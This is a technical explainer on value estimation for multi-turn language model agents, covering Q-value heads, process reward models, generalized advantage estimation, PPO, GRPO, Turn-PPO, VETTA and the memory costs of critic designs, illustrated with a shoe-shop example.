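# Q-value heads and process reward models for multi-turn language model agents

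## Values, Q-values and process rewards in multi-turn tasks

A language model agent is a language model that carries out a task by writing commands, which software runs in an environment such as a shopping website, a simulated kitchen or a computer's command line. The software then feeds the results back to the model. Most tasks take several actions, and the agent usually gets feedback on whether it succeeded only at the end. A Q-value head is a small output layer, attached to a language model, that estimates partway through a task how well the task will turn out after a given action. A process reward model (PRM) is any learned model that scores single steps of a task. The two ideas overlap because a Q-value estimate is an obvious score to give a step. Developers use both to train agents and to choose between candidate actions while an agent runs.

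Q-value heads and process reward models both belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of worked answers. Most of the vocabulary is older than language models.

### How an agent acts

At the start of a turn, the model receives the task instruction, the latest observation and some or all of the earlier exchange. It writes a response, usually a little reasoning followed by a command. The environment executes the command and returns a new observation. A turn consists of one complete response and the observation it produces. A trajectory is the record of an attempt from instruction to end. A rollout is a run of the agent in the environment that produces a whole trajectory or completes a partial one.

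*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) describes multi-turn tasks in the usual notation. The state $s_t$ is the whole history of observations and actions before turn $t$, and the action $a_t$ is the agent's complete response. The agent's model, also called the policy or actor, gives response $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. Each token in the same interaction can also be treated as an action. Choudhury separates the turn and token levels because the standard software for training language models on human feedback handles one response at a time, so it works only at the token level.

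### What a single final reward leaves open

An outcome reward is a score given once, at the end of the trajectory, and every earlier turn gets a reward of 0. An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty this creates. An agent has to buy a pair of shoes in a web shop. It has already searched, and the results page offers two products, A and B. The shop is deterministic, so the same click on the same page always opens the same next page. But the agent samples its responses, so it can succeed or fail from the same page. After a click on A, 3 of 4 continuations end in the right purchase, compared with 1 of 4 after a click on B. The agent clicks A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. The reward is 1 for the right purchase and 0 for anything else.

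Over 100 attempts this agent clicks A about 40 times and succeeds in 30 of them, and it clicks B about 60 times and succeeds in 15. A third of the 45 successes therefore contain the worse click, and 10 of the 55 failures contain the better one, so the reward of a single attempt is weak evidence about which click is better. The average reward over many attempts does show that A is better, but the results page is only one of several places where the agent had to choose.

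Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) that the problem grows with the length of the task, because the effect of one action gets mixed up with the effects of all the actions before and after it. Lin, Tang and colleagues note in *QLASS* (2025) that even a successful trajectory can contain wasteful or poor actions.

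### Value, Q-value and advantage

Three quantities describe how things stand in the middle of a task:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}r_{t+k}\,\Big|\,s_t=s\Big]$$

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}r_{t+k}\,\Big|\,s_t=s,\;a_t=a\Big]$$

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

The value $V$ is the expected future reward from situation $s$ if the agent keeps acting as it does now. The Q-value $Q$ is the expected future reward if the agent first takes action $a$ and then continues as usual. The advantage $A = Q - V$ measures how much better the action is than the agent's average behaviour in that situation. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards; at $\gamma=1$ it has no effect. With $\gamma=1$ and a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end, $V$ and $Q$ are probabilities of success.

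On the results page, $Q$ is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The value of the page is the average of these, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45. Subtracting this value from each $Q$ gives advantages of +0.30 for A and −0.20 for B. With the same weights, advantages always average to zero.

The superscript $\pi$ means that these values depend on the agent's policy as well as on the shop. Product B's Q-value is 0.25 for this agent. If the agent learned to notice its mistake and click "back", it would succeed more often from B's page, and B's Q-value would rise without any change to the shop. If the agent learned to click A every time, the value of the results page would rise to 0.75 and A's advantage would fall to zero.

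Nobody knows these quantities exactly in a real task, so a model has to estimate them. A critic is a model that estimates $V$ or $Q$ during an agent's training. It can share the agent's network or have its own.

### Reading a process reward off a value estimate

A process reward is a score for a single step of a trajectory. PRMs first became popular for mathematical reasoning, where the score usually records whether a step is correct. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, argue that this standard does not carry over to agents, whose actions have no clear-cut correctness. A wrong click on a website may cost nothing, because the agent can go straight back. A visit to the login page takes the agent away from the page where it wants to post a comment, yet it cannot post without logging in. Xi and colleagues would rather ask how close a step brings the agent to the goal, and value estimates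 answer that question in three ways:

| Process reward | Formula | Click on A | Click on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | $Q(s,a)$ | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Advantage | $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| Change in value | $V(s')-V(s)$ | +0.30 | −0.20 |

Here $s'$ is the situation after the step. Choudhury defines a PRM as the Q-value. Xi and colleagues train theirs on both the Q-value, which they call "promise", and the advantage, which they call "progress". (Confusingly, both named their method AgentPRM.)

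Q-value and advantage rank candidate actions in the same situation identically, since $V(s)$ is the same for all of them. Across situations, the rankings can differ. Suppose the agent has reached a page with value 0.90 and makes a careless click that lowers its chance of success to 0.80. That click has a higher Q-value than the good click on A, but its advantage is −0.10.

The advantage equals the change in value in this shop because the shop is deterministic and gives no intermediate rewards. Clicking on A always leads to A's page, so the Q-value of the click equals the value of the page. Xi and colleagues use this identity to compute an advantage from two successive Q-values. The identity fails for a single step when outcomes are random. Suppose A is out of stock one time in six, and its page has value 0 when it is out of stock and 0.90 otherwise. The Q-value of the click is still 0.75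 and its advantage still +0.30, but the change in value is now either +0.45 or −0.45, and only its average is +0.30. Choudhury stresses that agents often work in environments with unknown and random effects, so a builder should check that the environment is deterministic before relying on the identity.

Lin and colleagues describe a household task that required chilled lettuce. Their Q-value estimator gave the action "cool lettuce with fridge 1" a very high score and "close fridge 1" only 0.10. An agent without the estimator kept opening and closing the fridge until it ran out of steps. This is a single episode chosen as an illustration, so it does not show how often the estimator is right.

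### Generalized advantage estimation

During training, a critic typically supplies a value for each situation along a trajectory, and the environment supplies one outcome. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the subject of the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, turns these into an advantage for every step. It starts from the residual, which is the reward at a step plus the change in value:

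$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

It then adds up the residuals from that step onwards, giving less weight to later ones:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the estimate gives to later steps. In a successful shopping trajectory with $\gamma=1$, the agent clicks A, chooses the right colour and buys. The critic assigns values of 0.45, 0.75 and 0.90 to the states before these three actions, and the purchase earns a reward of 1. The value after the purchase is zero because the episode ends there.

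| Step | Residual | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.95$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click A | 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Choose colour | 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Buy | 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For the first step at $\lambda=0.95$ the sum is 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.15 + 0.95² × 0.10, or about 0.53.

At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate values cancel, and the estimate is the outcome minus the starting value, 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. If the purchase had failed, the estimate for the same click on A would have been −0.45. Three in four attempts through A succeed, so the estimates average 0.75 × 0.55 − 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.30, which is the true advantage, although no single attempt produces that number. At $\lambda=0$ the estimate is 0.30 every time if the critic is right. If the critic wrongly valued A's page at 0.50, the estimate would drop to 0.05, whereas at $\lambda=1$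 it would still be 0.55.

Raising $\lambda$ increases variance, while lowering it increases bias from the critic's errors. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful because more samples reduce variance, but a biased estimate can lead training to a poor solution no matter how much data is used. Bootstrapping means building one value estimate on a later one, as GAE does whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies GAE to agents at both the turn and token levels, setting $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 0.95 between turns and 1 between tokens.

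### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the standard way to train an agent with a critic. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe a loop: run the current policy, compute advantages (commonly by GAE), then take several optimisation passes over the same data. Each pass raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers that of the others, while the critic learns to reduce the squared error of its predictions. Reusing data can push the policy too far, so PPO maximises

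$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. If the click on A were a single choice with probability 0.4, the objective would stop rewarding any increase beyond 0.48. On seven simulated robotics tasks this clipped version had an average normalised score of 0.82, against −0.39 with no limit on the update.

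Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains without a critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, notes that PPO's value model is typically about as large as the policy, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that removing it leaves one fewer full set of weights in memory. GRPO makes several attempts at the same task, 64 per question in the original work. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four shopping attempts succeed, the successes get +1 and the failures −1. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, and in the direct multi-turn version so does every turn, as Chen and colleagues point out. A lucky success through product B therefore makes the click on B more likely. When all the attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing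 from the rewards, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) explains. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant with process rewards, in which a PRM scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point to the end.

### The environments

Much of the research on value estimates for agents uses a few simulated environments. Their episodes differ in length, and their rewards vary more than their shared names suggest.

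The running example is modelled on WebShop (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a deterministic copy of a shopping site with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 instructions from crowd workers. The agent searches, opens products, selects options and clicks "Buy", which ends the episode. The reward is the share of the requested attributes, options and price limit that the purchase satisfies, multiplied by a factor for the right type of product. A request for waterproof, soft-soled, black-and-blue sneakers under 90 dollars sets four conditions, so a waterproof pair within budget but with hard soles and the wrong colour scores 2/4 = 0.5. Success means a score of 1. Human experts visited 11.3 pages on average and succeeded 59.6% of the time, compared with 29% for the best agent of 2022. A seven-billion-parameter agent from Chen and colleagues now reaches 76.0%.

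*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) simulates household chores in text. It has six kinds of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, with 3,553 training tasks, 140 test tasks in familiar rooms and 134 in unfamiliar ones. The agent writes commands like "go to shelf 1", and if a command fails, the environment replies only that nothing happens. The agent either completes the task or fails.

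*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) has 30 types of school science task, including melting a substance and testing whether a fork conducts electricity. It is the exception to the single final reward, because each task has between 2 and 15 optional subgoals that raise the score towards 1. Many training set-ups do not use these intermediate rewards. Lin and colleagues use only the final score, and Chen and colleagues give a reward of 10 for complete success and 0 otherwise.

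| Environment | Average turns in the demonstrations of Lin and colleagues | Their turn limit at test time | Training turn limit of Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 4.9 | 5 | 15 |
| ALFWorld | 10.1 | 40 | 50 |
| ScienceWorld | 14.4 | 40 | 50 |

Step limits vary across papers, with Choudhury allowing 30 steps in ALFWorld and Wang and colleagues allowing 100 in ScienceWorld. Chen and colleagues also apply their all-or-nothing reward of 10 to WebShop, so buying the half-right sneakers brings no reward, and they deduct 0.1 for an invalid action in both WebShop and ALFWorld. A critic trained on this reward therefore predicts close to ten times the probability of a perfect purchase, whereas one trained on WebShop's own score predicts how closely the purchase is expected to match the request. This difference in reward alone may make value estimates from two papers on the same benchmark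 incomparable.

Terminal and software tasks are closer to what developers now use agents for. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines a terminal agent as one that makes progress mainly by running commands, reading their output and changing a machine whose state persists. The usual benchmark is Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks across 16 categories, including software engineering, security and data science. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task comes with a written instruction, an isolated container, a reference solution and tests that check the result. *TerminalWorld* (2026) contrasts such multi-step work with earlier benchmarks that asked a model only to translate a sentence into a shell command. The score is the share of tasks solved. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026),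 a GPT-5.5 agent that sends keystrokes to a persistent terminal session solved 21 of 36 development tasks. Jobs such as compiling a program or training a model can take many commands, and an early wrong setting may become apparent only when the tests run.

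## Choosing what the head predicts and where it reads

A language model normally ends in an output layer that turns the hidden state at each token position into one score per vocabulary token. A value head sits beside that layer or replaces it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general textbook, gives the simplest form, which uses a weight vector $w$ and a bias $b$ to turn a hidden state $h$ into a single number, $w^\top h+b$.

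Nothing in that formula settles whether the number is a V or a Q. The training target settles it, together with the position where the head reads. In most language models each position draws only on the tokens up to and including it. The hidden state at the last token before the agent's response therefore covers the state and nothing of the action, while the hidden state at the response's last token covers both. Write $h(x)$ for the hidden state after the model has read text $x$, and $y_1,\dots,y_L$ for the tokens of response $a$. A builder then has four main options:

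| Output | Formula | Numbers per turn |
|---|---|---|
| V of the turn | $V(s)=w^\top h(s)+b$ | 1 |
| Q of the turn | $Q(s,a)=w^\top h(s,a)+b$ | 1 |
| V at every token | $V(s,y_{<j})=w^\top h(s,y_{<j})+b$ | $L$ |
| Q for every vocabulary token | $Q(s,y_{<j},\cdot)=W\,h(s,y_{<j})+b$ | $L$ × vocabulary size |

In the last row, $W$ is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, and $b$ is a vector. Estimating V at every token takes little more compute than estimating it at one, because a critic produces all the estimates in one forward pass, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out.

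It is easy to get the position wrong by one. The value before token $j$ has to come from the hidden state at token $j-1$, because the state at token $j$ already includes the choice under evaluation. Chen and colleagues therefore use the critic's outputs from the last prompt token through the second-to-last response token. An output at the last response token would estimate Q for the whole action.

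### Ranking actions and computing advantages

On the results page of the shoe shop, V is 0.45 whichever product the agent is about to click, so the agent cannot choose between A and B from that value alone. It could open A's page, where V is 0.75, then go back and open B's page, where V is 0.25. That works when the agent can undo its action with a "back" button, but not when the action is making a purchase or deleting a file. With a Q head, the software appends each candidate click to a separate copy of the prompt, reads the head at the end of each copy, and gets 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B before the agent clicks anything.

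Computing advantages along a recorded trajectory requires only V. The residual in GAE depends on the reward and the values of the current and next states, and the record contains both states. *Are Value Functions Generalizable?*, which describes a web agent trained on live sites, uses that residual alone. Its critic predicts a scalar V at the last prompt token, and every token of the response receives the turn's residual as its advantage. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) also predicts V at the last prompt token, using a small two-layer network.

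The vocabulary-sized Q head ranks next tokens. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to language models as part of ILQL, a method that learns from recorded text. One model predicts V and a Q for every possible next token, and a second model imitates the recorded behaviour. During generation, ILQL adds $\beta(Q-V)$ to the second model's score for each token, where $\beta$ sets the weight of the advantage, $Q-V$. Suppose the clicks on A and B differ in one token, and the second model gives the two options probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. With advantages of +0.30 and −0.20 and $\beta=4$, the probability of A rises to 0.83.

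This head estimates a Q-value for every token in the vocabulary in one pass, but the data records what followed only one token at each position, so the other estimates rest on generalisation. Snell and colleagues found that these estimates could be badly wrong for tokens absent from the data, and added a loss term that pushes those tokens' Q-values down. The head also doesn't directly rank complete commands. Ranking them requires comparing the Q-value of each command's final token, given everything before it.

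### How large the heads are

Qwen2.5-7B, an open model common in agent research, has a hidden size of 3,584 and a vocabulary of 152,064. The sizes of the heads on this model follow by multiplication:

| Head on Qwen2.5-7B | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Linear, one output | 3,585 |
| Two layers with 1,024 hidden units, one output | 3.7 million |
| Linear, one output per vocabulary token | 545 million |
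| Two layers as in ILQL, one output per vocabulary token | 1.1 billion |

The ILQL row follows the design of Snell and colleagues. Their Q and V heads each have a hidden layer twice as wide as the model's hidden state, but the V head has a single output. They train two Q heads and use the lower prediction, a common guard against overestimation.

These counts matter for BOOST, a method that learns how much weight to give each real or synthetic trajectory in training. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) describes BOOST's linear heads as adding a negligible number of parameters. It also describes the Q head's output as a scalar, but gives the head a weight matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The matrix is probably correct, because the agent chooses each token with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$ or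 $\exp(\beta(Q-V))$ and so needs a Q-value for every token.

Q heads add far more parameters than the V head, whose size is negligible. A vocabulary-sized head on Qwen2.5-7B adds 7 to 8% to the model. BOOST uses GPT-2 for two of its three tasks. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 and hidden size of 768, one Q head has 38.6 million parameters, a third of the 117 million in the base model. The ILQL version of BOOST has two Q heads and keeps a second copy of each for an auxiliary model. Together, the four heads have about 154 million parameters, more than GPT-2 itself.

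For WebShop, Verma and colleagues use larger models, including Llama-3-8B, where one Q head has about 525 million parameters. They compress the frozen base model to 4 bits per weight, or about 4 gigabytes. Four Q heads at 16 bits would take slightly more memory than that. Duplicating the heads still takes much less memory than duplicating an uncompressed eight-billion-parameter model, the comparison that motivates their design. But a builder planning memory for a "lightweight head" should check its output dimension first.

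### ArCHer and the turn-level critic

A turn-level critic has to carry the final outcome back through only a handful of turns, rather than through every one of the thousands of tokens the agent may have written. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues introduced the turn-level critic for language agents as part of the training method in *ArCHer* (2024). In their experiments, token-level ILQL took more than ten days to converge on one task, while imitating the best attempts took less than a day.

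ArCHer runs two learning processes at once. A critic learns Q and V for complete responses, while the actor still learns token by token:

1. The Q head learns to predict the reward of a turn plus the value of the next state.
2. The actor samples new responses in recorded situations, and the V head learns the average Q of those responses.
3. The actor receives $Q-V$ as a reward at the end of each sampled response and adjusts its token probabilities accordingly.

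Steps 2 and 3 work only because Q can score untried actions. The environment never executes the newly sampled responses, so a V-only critic would have no next state from which to compute an advantage.

The actor in most experiments was GPT-2. The critic was a separate model, RoBERTa-base, which reads text in both directions and summarises it at a special token. Two Q heads and two V heads shared this backbone. Zhou and colleagues also tried GPT-2 as the critic, reading at the end-of-sequence token. This critic learned slightly more slowly at first but then matched RoBERTa, so reading at the end of the action also works in a left-to-right model.

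On Twenty Questions, where the agent must identify a hidden word, ArCHer reached an average return of −17 with fewer than 1,000 samples, while PPO needed more than 100,000. On WebShop, a GPT-2 agent trained with ArCHer outperformed the much larger GPT-3.5 with an expert-written prompt. ArCHer also reuses old trajectories, which PPO discards, so the hundredfold gain in sample efficiency can't be attributed to turn-level values alone.

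An earlier dialogue method, CHAI, also had a critic for whole utterances. It sampled five responses from a frozen model and picked the one with the highest Q-value. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, CHAI often improved faster than ArCHer at first but finished lower. They suspect that reranking a frozen model's output leaves little room for improvement.

The ArCHer paper also gives a theoretical argument for a turn-level critic. Under its assumptions, the worst-case bound on the error in estimated advantages is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times larger for a token-level critic, where $L$ is the maximum response length in tokens. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $L=64$, the factor is 7.6. This compares two upper bounds, so actual errors could differ by much less. However, in one of the paper's experiments, on Guess My City, where responses are longer and more varied, adding a token-level value estimate to ArCHer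 improved results by a large margin.

### Turn-PPO

*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the turn-level critic in PPO, but trains it to predict V instead of Q. The critic outputs a scalar V at the last token of each user query or environment output. GAE runs over turns, so each response gets a single advantage. Training takes the same compute as token-level PPO because the model still processes the same text.

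Li and colleagues argue that token-level values are hard to learn in multi-turn tasks because each step within a response adds one token the agent chooses, while the step between responses adds a whole page of environment output. They believe this mixture pushes the critic towards averaged, less accurate values.

Discounting is a more concrete difference. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward five turns away keeps 95% of its weight. The same reward a thousand tokens away keeps 0.004%. Li and colleagues therefore had to fix $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ at 1 for token-level PPO, but could tune them for turns, where 0.99 and 0.9 worked well. They tested the methods on WebShop and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and cannot undo a bad push:

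| Average reward | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning | Training collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Training collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Training collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The WebShop gains over token-level PPO are 0.01 to 0.03, with no error bars, and I would not choose a design on them.

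The Sokoban gains are larger. Turn-PPO also applies PPO's clipping to the whole response instead of each token, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the critic.

Chen and colleagues later ran both methods themselves, with token-level advantages linked across turns, alongside their own method, VETTA:

| Success rate | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO | VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, reward only at the end | 35.4% | 78.1% | 84.9% |
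| Sokoban, intermediate rewards | 29.2% | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| ScienceWorld | 40.6% | 50.7% | 52.2% |

Turn-level values clearly work better than token-level values here. On WebShop, though, token-level PPO slightly outperformed Turn-PPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter agent.

### VETTA: values at both levels

VETTA estimates both kinds of value with two linear heads on one critic. The turn head reads at the last prompt token. The token head reads there too, and then before each later token of the response:

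$$V^{\text{turn}}_k=w_{\text{turn}}^\top h_{k,1}+b_{\text{turn}},\qquad V^{\text{tok}}_{k,j}=w_{\text{tok}}^\top h_{k,j}+b_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $k$ numbers the turns and $h_{k,j}$ is the hidden state just before token $j$. Each head has its own training target, and GAE runs separately over turns and over generated tokens, skipping the environment's text. This produces one advantage for the response and one for each token in it. VETTA combines them after subtracting the response's average token advantage:

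$$A_{k,j}=A^{\text{turn}}_k+\alpha\Big(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j}-\frac{1}{L_k}\sum_{i=1}^{L_k}A^{\text{tok}}_{k,i}\Big)$$

The bracketed term averages to zero over the response, so the turn advantage sets the average credit. The token part only redistributes credit around that average, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly.

The shoe shop shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose that the agent clicks B, the worse product, and gets lucky. Its response has three tokens, "click[", "B" and "]". The value is 0.45 until the agent writes "B" and 0.25 afterwards. Since VETTA sets $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1 between tokens, each token advantage is the outcome, 1, minus the value before that token. Take the turn advantage to be exactly right, at −0.20, and $\alpha$ to be 1:

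| Token | Value before it | Token advantage | Plain sum | VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "click[" | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.27 |
| "B" | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.27 |
| "]" | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.55 | −0.07 |
| Average | | 0.62 | 0.42 | −0.20 |

Plain addition makes the bad click more likely because every token advantage includes the lucky outcome. Over many attempts the luck would average out, but each update would be noisier. Centring removes the outcome from the token part, leaving the response's average token value minus the value before the token in question, as Chen and colleagues derive for this setting.

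They caution that this remainder does not measure what would happen if the agent replaced a particular token. In a successful ALFWorld episode, "take" received +0.18 and "from" received −0.70 within the same useful command. "From" scored lower because the critic's value estimate was higher by the time the agent reached it, not because the word was a mistake. *Are Value Functions Generalizable?* objects to token-level credit on similar grounds, calling different advantages within one action noisy and meaningless.

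Chen and colleagues tested the combination rule on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter agent and $\alpha=3$:

| Advantage given to the actor | Value heads trained | Success rate | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn plus centred token | Both | 72.8% | 83.6 |
| Turn plus token, plain addition | Both | 55.0% | 79.0 |
| Token only | Both | 67.4% | 84.9 |
| Turn only | Both | 59.8% | 74.5 |
| Token only | Token | 44.8% | 56.8 |
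| Turn only | Turn | 68.0% | 84.5 |

The 17.8-point gap between centring and plain addition is 89 of the 500 test tasks, too many to be explained by the choice of tasks. But each row reports a single training run evaluated with a single random seed. Setting $\alpha$ to 3 also favours centring, because 3 was the best of three values that Chen and colleagues tried for the centred rule, and under plain addition it triples the noise from the outcome as well.

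The advantage over a plain turn-level critic is only 4.8 points, and it depends on $\alpha$. In a separate test with three decoding seeds, VETTA's WebShop success was 59.7% at $\alpha=1$, 65.7% at 2 and 73.8% at 3. On ALFWorld, success fell as $\alpha$ rose, from 91.9% at 1 to 79.8% at 3. A builder who adopts the rule will probably need to tune $\alpha$ for each environment. Turn-level values alone are a reasonable place to start, since they don't have this parameter.

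### Sharing a backbone between value heads

With two kinds of value to predict, a builder can train two critics or put two heads on one. Chen and colleagues compared these options, plus a single head trained on both targets. Every backbone in the test was a shortened one with two transformer layers:

| Critic | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| One backbone, two heads | 93.6% | 72.8% |
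| One backbone, one head | 91.4% | 65.0% |
| Two independent critics | 89.3% | 58.4% |

The shared backbone with two heads did best, even though the independent critics together had about twice as many parameters. On ALFWorld, it beat the independent critics by only six episodes out of 140. Its lead on WebShop was much larger, but both results come from single runs with one decoding seed. All three versions kept the critic separate from the actor, so the test only covers sharing between value heads and is not evidence for attaching a value head to the agent's own network.

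Separate heads do not always help. *TPPO* (2026) trains a critic for reasoning tasks whose first output is a starting estimate and whose later outputs are changes to it. Using separate heads for the estimate and the changes made training less stable than using one shared head. This result may differ from VETTA's because TPPO's outputs add up to a single running value, whereas VETTA's heads predict returns over two different sequences of decisions.

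### One head for each type of reward

A critic can also have a separate head for each type of reward. In VETTA's version of WebShop, the agent earns 10 for a perfect purchase and loses 0.1 for each invalid action. A scalar critic predicts only the total. If the agent has a 45% chance of success and will make one invalid action on average, the undiscounted value is 10 × 0.45 − 0.1 = 4.4, and the two parts can't be recovered from that number.

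*Reward-Wise Value Estimation for Multi-Reward Optimization in Large Language Models*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes one critic with a separate head for each reward. It includes a proof that the multi-head critic's loss has a lower irreducible error (the part that fitting cannot remove) than a single-head critic's. In experiments on multi-turn search and mathematical reasoning, the design improved both the critic and the policy under PPO. For image generation, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that separate heads on a shared backbone beat a single head on all three rewards tested.

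Each linear head adds only 3,585 parameters on Qwen2.5-7B. Separate predictions also let a developer change the reward weights without relearning the current policy's values. If the developer raised the penalty for an invalid action from 0.1 to 0.5, the same two predictions would give a value of 4.0. The critic would need further training only once the agent began to act differently in response.

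## Attaching the head to the agent or to a separate model

A scalar head has a few thousand parameters, while the backbone that supplies its hidden states has billions. A builder has to decide which backbone the head reads from, and whether training the value estimate may change that backbone. Training moves each weight along a gradient, the direction that reduces a loss. An agent with a critic has two losses. The policy loss raises the probability of good actions, and the value loss is usually the squared error of the predicted value. The four common arrangements differ in which weights each loss can change:

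| Arrangement | Policy loss changes | Value loss changes |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | The agent's backbone and language output layer | The agent's backbone and the value head |
| Stop-gradient | The agent's backbone and language output layer | The value head only |
| Frozen backbone | The agent | The value head only, on a second model that stays fixed |
| Separate critic | The agent | The critic's own backbone and value head |

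### What "sharing the backbone" can mean

Papers use this phrase for different designs. Lin and colleagues use it for their QNet, the Q-value estimator from the chilled-lettuce episode. The QNet starts from the fine-tuned agent's weights, with a two-layer head on top, and learns by squared error to predict Q-values taken from a search tree. Its parameters are separate from the agent's, so the two sets of weights diverge from the first training step. The models share only an architecture and initial weights, so the QNet counts as a separate critic in the table above. When the agent acts, it proposes candidate actions and the QNet scores them, so both models have to be loaded.

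This kind of "sharing" still requires memory for one more model than using a single network both to act and to predict values. In VETTA, two value heads share a backbone, and the agent has its own. One way to check whether the agent and value head in a codebase use the same live network is to update the agent once and see whether the value predicted for a fixed page changes immediately.

### Memory and compute

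Training in mixed precision with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes about 16 bytes per trained parameter. The 16-bit weight takes 2 bytes, its gradient 2, a 32-bit copy of the weight 4, and the two running averages that Adam keeps take 8. Qwen2.5-7B has 7.6 billion parameters, so training all of it takes 7.6 × 16, or about 122 GB. That excludes activations, the intermediate results that the software stores in order to compute gradients. The same arithmetic gives the cost of adding a value estimator:

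| Added to a 7.6-billion-parameter agent | Trained parameters | Extra memory before activations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head, one output | 3,585 | 57 KB |
| Two-layer head, one output | 3.7 million | 59 MB |
| Linear head, one output per vocabulary token | 545 million | 8.7 GB |
| Second backbone, frozen, at 2 bytes per parameter | None | 15 GB |
| Separate critic, fully trained | 7.6 billion | 122 GB |

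A scalar head on the agent adds almost no memory, while a separate critic doubles the total memory to about 244 GB. Neither the agent nor the critic fits on one 80 GB GPU. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) points out that a builder can move the critic's data to the host computer's memory, but the transfers take extra time.

Training every weight of a critic the size of GPT-OSS-120B would take about 1.9 terabytes of memory at 16 bytes per weight. Choi and colleagues ran short of memory for a critic of that size and used LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Only the trained weights need 16 bytes each, so a LoRA critic on the 7.6-billion-parameter model would need the 15 GB for the fixed weights and relatively little more.

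A separate critic also needs its own forward pass over every trajectory to make predictions and its own backward pass to compute gradients. Choi and colleagues estimate that this roughly doubles the computation needed for optimisation. Total training time rises by less, because the critic doesn't run while the agent is acting in the environment. A head on the agent's own network can reuse hidden states that the agent's training already computes.

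### Joint training

Grigsby, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *VLM Q-Learning*, train a single network with both losses. Their agents are vision-language models, which read images as well as text, with between 1.9 and 4.6 billion parameters. The usual language output layer chooses tokens. Beside it sits a Q head with one output per vocabulary token. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}}$$

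where $\lambda$ is a weight, unrelated to the $\lambda$ in GAE. The language layer receives gradients only from the policy loss and the Q head only from the value loss. The backbone receives both.

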